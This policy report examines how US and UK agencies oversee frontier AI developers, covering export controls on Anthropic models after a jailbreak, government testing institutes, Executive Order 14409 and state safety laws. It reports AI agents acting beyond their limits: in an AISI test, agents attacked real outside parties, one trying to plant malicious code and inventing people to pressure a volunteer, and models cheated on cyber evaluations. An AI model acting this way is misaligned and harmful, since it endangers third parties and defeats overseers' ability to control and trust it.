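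The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors. Its antifraud rules cover both private and listed companies that sell shares, so it could bring a case against a developer that lied to investors about how it contains its models. A stock market listing adds regular disclosure duties. Anthropic had filed for a listing by July 2026, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. But these duties cover what matters to shareholders, so a developer might not have to disclose a break-in at another company that cost the developer little, even if it was a serious warning about the developer's models.

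The Justice Department has the best tools for finding out what happened after a break-in, because prosecutors can get search warrants and question witnesses before a grand jury. One provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes recklessly causing damage, but only by someone who intentionally accessed a computer without permission, so carelessness about a sandbox is not enough. Prosecutors can settle a case on terms that include an outside monitor, but this kind of correction comes long after the event.

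CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, works mainly through advice. Sharma and Rozenshtein group it with agencies whose guidance is influential but not binding. A 2022 law directed it to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but that duty falls on the organisations attacked. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

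The Energy Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, have rare expertise but little authority over developers. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapons design, even when a private person produces it. The act might cover a model that could explain how to build a nuclear bomb, but it does not address a model escaping a sandbox. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, asks the NSA to assess models' cyber abilities. As Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out, the order invokes no statute, so developers participate voluntarily.

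### The June 2026 export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. BIS usually publishes its controls as rules, but it can also send a company a confidential "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. In August 2022 it used such a letter to stop Nvidia selling certain AI chips to China and Russia without a licence.

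Officials were already uneasy about Anthropic's Mythos models, which can find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) says Anthropic first shared Mythos with 12 American companies in April so that they could repair their own software, then gradually widened the group. Citing the Washington Post, it reports that the government approved a list of 111 organisations and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The NSA was nevertheless pushing for emergency export controls before the next models came out.

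On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners and Fable 5 to the public. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that got past some of Fable's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

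The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by ten that night it had switched off both models for everyone.

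On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove puts the number of partners at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed offline until Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, and returned to the public the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that, in exchange, Anthropic promised to actively look for and address security problems, tell officials about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models.

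### The government's case and Anthropic's

The administration complained about Anthropic's conduct as much as about the flaw. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official says the company did not take the request for a fix seriously enough. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix or withdraw Fable. Sacks said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon. Another official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The letter itself gave a different reason, which was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

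Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws found this way were minor and already known. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

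After two weeks of tests, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to demonstrate an attack on only one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming work more often. CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

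Anthropic chose and ran these comparisons itself, but it published much more than the government did. If weaker models can do everything in Amazon's report, the report was a poor reason to withdraw Fable. But the comparisons don't show what a more skilled attacker could do with the same flaw, which officials may have feared. Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic had added one classifier and promised closer cooperation, which suggests that either the flaw was modest or cooperation was much of what officials wanted.

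### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second, the rule behind certain "is informed" letters, concerns military intelligence in a specific set of countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd to use this rule against foreign nationals from every country.

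The larger problem for export controls is that the model's weights never leave Anthropic's computers when someone uses Fable. The user sends text to those computers and gets text back. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the technology behind it stays where it is, and companies have relied on those opinions since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS did not already have this power.

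Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the export regulations control information needed to develop or use other controlled items. Commerce could argue that if the software for a cyberattack is controlled, a model's explanation of how to build it might also be controlled. But this argument covers only particular answers. To justify blocking every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop those answers, which the two sides disagreed about.

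Commerce might also point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The Harvard analysis counters by comparing this to ordinary software. The deemed export rule excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The rule has therefore not treated technology as released just because someone could extract it with a lot of work.

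Experts disagree about how serious these problems are. Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis is at least plausible. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court had little time to rule.

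Model weights are clearly technology under export law, so giving a foreign researcher access to them is probably a deemed export. BIS may therefore have firmer authority over who works on an unreleased model than over who uses a released one. But this authority is a crude way to oversee development, because BIS could exclude researchers because of their nationality while their American colleagues continued the same experiment. Rozenshtein also warns that such a control could shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

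### Speed without a standard

Under the June controls, the shutdown came about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent. Commerce could act this fast because it did not need to publish a draft rule or persuade a judge first. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials believed, this would have been the right speed, because attackers would have used it during the months an ordinary rule takes.

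But Commerce had no published test for when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify withdrawing a model. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for one. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) lists their questions, including whether Commerce had judged other models by the same standard, what would persuade it to restore access, and who would decide. Anthropic says that probably no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so a standard that required this would stop every release.

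After the episode, Anthropic began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They propose to score a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it. This looks sensible, and these companies have much of the relevant knowledge, but they are also writing the test for when the government should act against them.

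The procedure was also flawed, because Anthropic's first formal notice did not describe the government's specific concern and the company had no hearing to challenge it. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved it before its release. If so, a developer could do what officials asked and still lose its product three days after launch.

Commerce also had no milder measure ready. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, criticises the lack of any proportionate remedy between private pressure and an emergency ban. A regulator with a wider range of orders could have made Anthropic block the specific technique, or given it a week to install a better classifier. The exemption of 26 June was more measured, but by then companies defending important systems had also been without Mythos 5 for two weeks.

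The controls had effects beyond Anthropic. On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress, which argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, also questions how voluntary the new federal process is. Once officials have used an emergency power, they can get much of what they want by request, but nobody outside those discussions can see what they asked for or why.

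### Pressure through procurement

The government can also influence developers as a customer. Courts generally let a president attach conditions to federal contracts if they have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing. LawAI thinks an order putting AI safety clauses in federal AI contracts would probably survive a challenge. Such clauses could cover training and testing as well as finished products, so they are one of the few existing tools that could regulate development directly. A company could avoid them by giving up federal business.

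The best-known use of this pressure so far had a different aim. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which the government had never before done to an American business. The designation barred the military from using Anthropic's models and contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

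The courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which it made under two different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The dispute was about how the military could use finished models, and it gave no agency authority over how Anthropic trains or tests them.

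## Government testing institutes and voluntary review before release

The agencies that can punish a frontier developer mostly lack the staff to judge its models. CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom have such staff but no power over developers, so they test models with the companies' agreement, often before release. In June 2026 the White House ordered a separate review of models that are good at hacking. That review is also voluntary, although OpenAI delayed a major release at the government's request before officials had written the rules.

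### How a testing institute works

Before a test, the developer agrees to give the institute access to a model, and the institute agrees to protect the developer's secrets. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for publishing the results. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

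The institute then decides which models are worth testing. AISI said in 2024 that it had focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the institute measures hacking ability. Staff build a cyber range, a realistic simulated network, and give an AI agent a task to carry out alone over many steps, such as finding protected data. Developers let AISI switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, as the developers do in their own tests. Other AISI teams try to break the filters, or check whether a model working as a coding assistant would sabotage safety research.

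AISI found in 2026 that agents appear more capable when testers let them use more computing power, so a poor score may mean that the testers stopped too early. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so a model may also get a good score by finding a shortcut.

Finally, the institute sends its findings to the developer, which decides whether to fix anything. The developer may also mention the findings in the model's system card, a public document about its abilities and risks. If the developer ignores them, neither institute can stop the release. Companies still have a reason to take part because government testers can bring national security expertise that a company would struggle to hire.

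### CAISI and AISI compared

The company that gets most of CAISI's attention may spend more in a day than CAISI spends in a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It puts AISI's funding at almost six times as much. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, leaves out the loan and puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Both comparisons imply that AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

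| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST, in the US Commerce Department | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Annual budget (2026) | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff (2026) | About 30 | More than three times as many |
| Legal position | No statute sets out its duties; no regulatory powers | Part of a ministry; no regulatory powers |
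| Published findings | Own reports on models paused in June 2026 | Frequent reports on named models |
| Influence | Little visible effect on the June 2026 export controls | Works with the National Cyber Security Centre; its chief technology officer advises the prime minister |

CAISI used to publish more. In late 2024, its predecessor and AISI published the results of their joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the president's new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Associated Press found in November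 that CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing its research.

Some of CAISI's work still appears through partners. In July AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test of chemistry risks developed through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But neither includes CAISI's findings on an unreleased American model. Publication matters more for an institute with no power to block a release, because customers and legislators can pressure a developer only if they know about a problem.

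Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's testing, because CAISI may have reported some privately, but better evidence that its influence is limited. CAISI also apparently tested Fable days before the June export controls without much effect on the decision to impose them. Nobody in the federal government or at a developer is legally required to act on CAISI's advice. The same is broadly true of AISI, but its staff have closer links to the officials who make decisions.

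Congress has considered strengthening CAISI. In late June a House committee worked on the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's current role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most the committee could authorise under House rules. A discussion draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. That would give CAISI more money than AISI, but funding alone would not require developers to submit or fix models.

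### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after calling off the signing of an earlier draft he feared was too burdensome. The main change cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for using it. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides after consulting the national cyber director, CISA and other officials. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to improve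 the security of critical infrastructure.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that this rules out an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration, while the rest of the section creates the test such a regulator would need.

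The 30-day review comes before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which may itself be well before public release. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out that this could keep the model from AISI and independent evaluators such as METR until the review ends. If so, AISI, the better-funded institute, would lose testing time to a review meant to improve safety.

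The test also covers only hacking. Under the order as written, a model that could help someone design a dangerous biological virus would not qualify if it was poor at breaking into computers. The order also does not give CAISI a role by name, though NIST's director takes part in the consultations. CyberScoop nevertheless described CAISI in July as an important centre for federal testing and said the White House had made its work more prominent.

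Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models on them, but hiding the threshold is harder to justify. Dean Ball, a co-author of the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, objected that most laboratory staff lack security clearances, so researchers might not know whether the order covered the model they were training. Samuel Hammond, his colleague at the Foundation for American Innovation, suggested letting anyone submit a model to a secret NSA test while a civilian agency ran the wider process. This would keep the questions secret while giving the results to the people who need them.

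### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, but at the government's request it limited the model to a few partners that day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The company told the government who the partners were, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the federal government vetted them. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, the day after officials approved a wider launch.

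The framework was not due until 1 August, so OpenAI waited for approval under rules that officials had not finished writing. On the day of the limited release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to get approval.

The approval also had little bearing on GPT-5.6's part in the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's internal tests that month.

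The White House completed the framework by its deadline, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. On 4 August officials discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that they had no plans to publish it. Nolan (2026) says in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements.

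Nolan's sources describe a framework covering closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Under the framework, a group of officials from across the administration would run the reviews, and companies should submit models as close to launch as possible.

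Officials learn more about what customers will receive by testing a nearly finished model, but by then the developer may have used the model internally for months. The framework reportedly limits employees' access to a model during the review, so it could interrupt internal use for up to 30 days. None of the existing US laws discussed so far clearly gives the government that power. But because the framework is secret and voluntary, outsiders cannot tell whether companies follow this limit.

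The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials can test these models after release, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it, so a review before release would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one. The strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to give them to the NSA before release. Some American companies that build open models worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

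CBS News confirmed on 10 September that the White House had still not made its framework for testing AI models public (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The framework remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered, who could read it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

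### The argument that this is licensing

Adam Conner, a vice president at the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now sets the standard for the most powerful models, influences who gets them early and decides when the public can have them. He says no single step amounts to licensing but that together they do, because companies saw what happened to Anthropic in June and know what might happen to them if they refuse a request.

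Conner's main concern is abuse. Officials could delay one company's model while approving a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election. He presents these as possibilities and does not show that either has happened. He also accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but he wants Congress to grant that power openly, make it temporary, and require disclosure and court review.

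Some conservatives agree about the licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors, and that it might be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden.

The administration replies that a flexible arrangement suits a technology that changes this quickly. In the order's opening section, it says that burdensome regulation would stifle innovation and promises to work closely with industry as AI's abilities evolve. David Sacks argued that 30 days was short enough for companies to take part without delaying their releases. He said the order should apply only to models, such as Mythos, that are much better at hacking than earlier ones, not to every new version. He acknowledged that the review could grow into something like drug regulation, but pointed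 out that the order forbids a licensing requirement and said President Trump would not allow one.

Flexibility helps because officials can change a classified test within days when models become capable of a new kind of attack. But Sacks's promise about delays did not hold for GPT-5.6, which reached the public 13 days later than OpenAI had planned. The delay happened before the framework existed, so the finished version may work better.

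The arrangement is legally voluntary, so OpenAI would have committed no offence by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a formal permit requirement without a statute behind it. An informal request, however, leaves a judge with no order to review. The government therefore gets much of the control that a licence would give it, without the published criteria and right of appeal that licensing usually gives companies.

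### How many models can thirty people test?

To estimate how much a small institute could do in 30 days, suppose CAISI had to review every covered model alone, with 20 of its roughly 30 staff working on these tests and the others handling management, standards and foreign models. If five developers each submitted six models a year and each review took the full 30 days, CAISI would conduct 30 reviews a year, or 900 days of review. On average, about 2.5 models (900 divided by 365) would be under review at any time.

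| Covered models per developer each year | Reviews each year | Average number under review | Testers available for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.8 | Up to 20 |
| 6 | 30 | 2.5 | About 8 |
| 10 | 50 | 4.1 | About 5 |

Some months would be busier than the averages suggest. In the middle case, if submissions arrived at random, four or more models would be under review at once almost a quarter of the time, leaving at most five testers for each. Real releases are probably more clustered than random arrivals, because developers respond to their competitors.

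Under Sacks's narrow reading of the order, CAISI would be near the top row, where a month might allow a serious examination. If the NSA counted most new versions as covered models, CAISI would be near the bottom. Five people could run standard tests in a month, but they would struggle to read long records of what the agents did or investigate surprising results. The unpublished definition of a covered model therefore determines both which companies face a review and how thorough it can be.

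OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, published in June, would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a model under this plan. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's ability to keep up, and a developer would benefit if CAISI were underfunded.

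Executive Order 14409 has a related weakness. It limits the government's access to a model to 30 days. But as the policy analyst Neil Chilson noted when Trump signed the order, it sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or which partners may receive it afterwards. Officials could use those steps to delay a release they disliked. A fixed deadline, with one extension allowed for reasons given in writing, would limit both problems, but only if the evaluator had enough staff to finish most reviews on time.

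Khan thinks this is achievable. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so she suggests government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Money alone would not be enough, because researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure some of the risks in OpenAI's plan, such as a loss of human control over AI.

### The accident in AISI's own test

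On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. In 10 of the runs, agents had taken actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

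AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so this was not a sandbox escape. It had also switched off the developers' filters. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. Mistakes in some of the tasks made them look impossible to solve by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly prepared runs. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, but the agents' actions had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no system designed to watch the tests as they ran.

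AISI told the affected parties, published a detailed account that is useful to other testers, and promised tighter internet controls and live monitoring. It was more open than a government body might have been. But it had made some of the same mistakes as the companies it tests, so expertise in judging dangerous models evidently does not guarantee that an institute will handle them safely.

AISI answers to ministers through its parent department, and Parliament can question them. AISI's report on the incident mentions no outside regulator responsible for checking the institute's containment before a test. AISI planned to have METR review the incident, and the two were still agreeing the review's scope when AISI published the report. METR has the right expertise, but helping to set the terms of its own investigation gives AISI the same advantage that OpenAI had after the Hugging Face break-in.

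The problem is greater in the United States, where the NSA's director helps set the secret standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. Many of these centres already do classified work and do not depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

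This would help catch errors in the government's judgements, but would not necessarily make its tests safer to run. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding details of many frontier models could attract attackers. The public might never learn that a model had escaped during a classified test. A government that requires developers to contain their models could apply the same rules to its own testers, and give an inspector outside the testing agency enough clearance to check that they comply.

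## State laws in California, New York and Illinois, and federal preemption

Federal review of frontier models is voluntary, so developers' binding duties in the United States come mainly from laws in three states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027. The Trump administration wants Congress to replace state AI laws with one national rule, which could end the New York and Illinois laws before anyone learns how well they work.

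### Three versions of one law

All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to tell the state about serious incidents. California also fines large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Bailey also values transparency for holding developers to their safety commitments.

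Holding a company to its own safety framework lets the state enforce standards that it lacks the expertise to write. But a company that promises a specific test before every release takes on more legal risk than one that promises to assess risks "as appropriate", so its lawyers have a reason to make each new version of the framework vaguer. SB 53 lists topics the framework must cover and requires the company to explain any important change within 30 days, but it does not set a minimum level of safety.

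New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She thought the original's duties were too broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the Act much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

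Illinois went further in July by making large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) set out the law's penalties and start dates.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |
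| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

California requires developers to report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority such as the police within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will require developers to report incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also requires incident reports.

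The difference in deadlines could matter in an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. If the break-in had counted as a reportable incident and the reporting period had started with that alarm, New York's deadline would have fallen on 22 July and California's on 3 August. An early report gives officials a chance to warn other possible victims. Early reports are usually incomplete, and OpenAI was still working out what its agents had done, but a developer can correct a report later.

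### What a state office can do with a report

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) mostly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Developers submit their reports through its Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The analysts there already deal with break-ins, so this arrangement makes sense for a model that breaks into a company's servers, but less so for one that deceives its developer during a safety test.

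The office must review each incident report developers submit. It can pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, after considering whether this would expose trade secrets or create a security risk. It must also give the legislature an anonymised summary of the incidents each year. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders may learn little more than the number of incidents and roughly what happened.

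SB 53 does not let the office inspect a laboratory, test a model or order a developer to stop. Suppose a company reports that a model it uses internally switched off a monitoring system, and that staff fixed the problem the same day. The short statement the law requires would not show an analyst at the office whether the fix was adequate. The analyst could ask the company for more information or take the matter to the attorney general, who can issue subpoenas.

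Secrecy makes the analyst's job even harder. SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, limits access to reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know. This is a sensible protection against theft, since a summary of an unreleased model's abilities would interest rival companies and foreign governments. But it also means very few people in the office see the reports, and the law doesn't require any of them to be an AI specialist. Even CAISI, whose main job is testing models, has only about 30 staff.

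New York's arrangement looks stronger on paper because the new office can write rules, so it could ask for more detailed reports without new legislation. Its parent department already supervises banks and insurers and has required them to report cyber incidents within 72 hours since 2017, so it has experience getting information from reluctant companies. But bank examiners are not trained to judge whether a sandbox can contain a frontier model, and the office will have to compete with AI developers for people who are.

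A proposed ballot measure in California would also create a specialist regulator, an independent California AI Safety Commission with authority over frontier companies, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026). The report was published in January, before the summer's break-ins made the limits of the existing arrangement obvious.

### Enforcement so far

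New York and Illinois can't enforce their laws until 2027, and California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 as of early December 2026. The attorney general's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in may still lead to one, even though the break-in did not trigger the duty to report.

The clearest public accusation is against OpenAI, which had committed to publishing risk assessments, including of the danger that people could lose control of a model. In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said the company had not done so for its latest models, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). If OpenAI's framework contains the commitment and the assessments were missing, the attorney general could build much of a case from public documents.

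A violation inside the company is much harder to detect. If staff skip a test that the framework promises and the published report describes the testing only in general terms, outsiders will probably never know. California protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers or violations, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Illinois's auditors should find more of these cases, but only from 2028. Until then, regulators will tend to catch carelessness in what companies publish more often than in their research.

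### Would the fines deter anyone?

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is larger than the gain from breaking the rule.

A hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual revenue has promised in its framework to do a safety assessment that would delay a new model by two weeks. The model is expected to earn $10 million in profit a week, so skipping the assessment would gain the company $20 million. If there is a 25% chance that the state finds out and wins the maximum fine for a single violation, the expected fine in California is $250,000, or one eightieth of the gain.

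| Maximum fine | Amount for this developer | Expected fine at a 25% chance | Chance needed to outweigh a $20 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $250,000 | Impossible, even at 100% |
| New York or Illinois, one later violation | $3 million | $750,000 | Impossible, even at 100% |
| EU, 3% of worldwide turnover | $1.5 billion | $375 million | Just over 1.3% |

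This developer takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. Even a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for California's heaviest duties, takes in more than $1.3 million a day. The fine is smaller than the gain even if the company is certain to pay it, so better detection would not solve the problem.

California could fix this by tying the ceiling to revenue. The present ceiling of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The same percentage would allow a $100 million fine for the developer in the example, and a 25% chance of paying it would outweigh the $20 million gain. A ceiling of 0.2% would still be far below the EU's.

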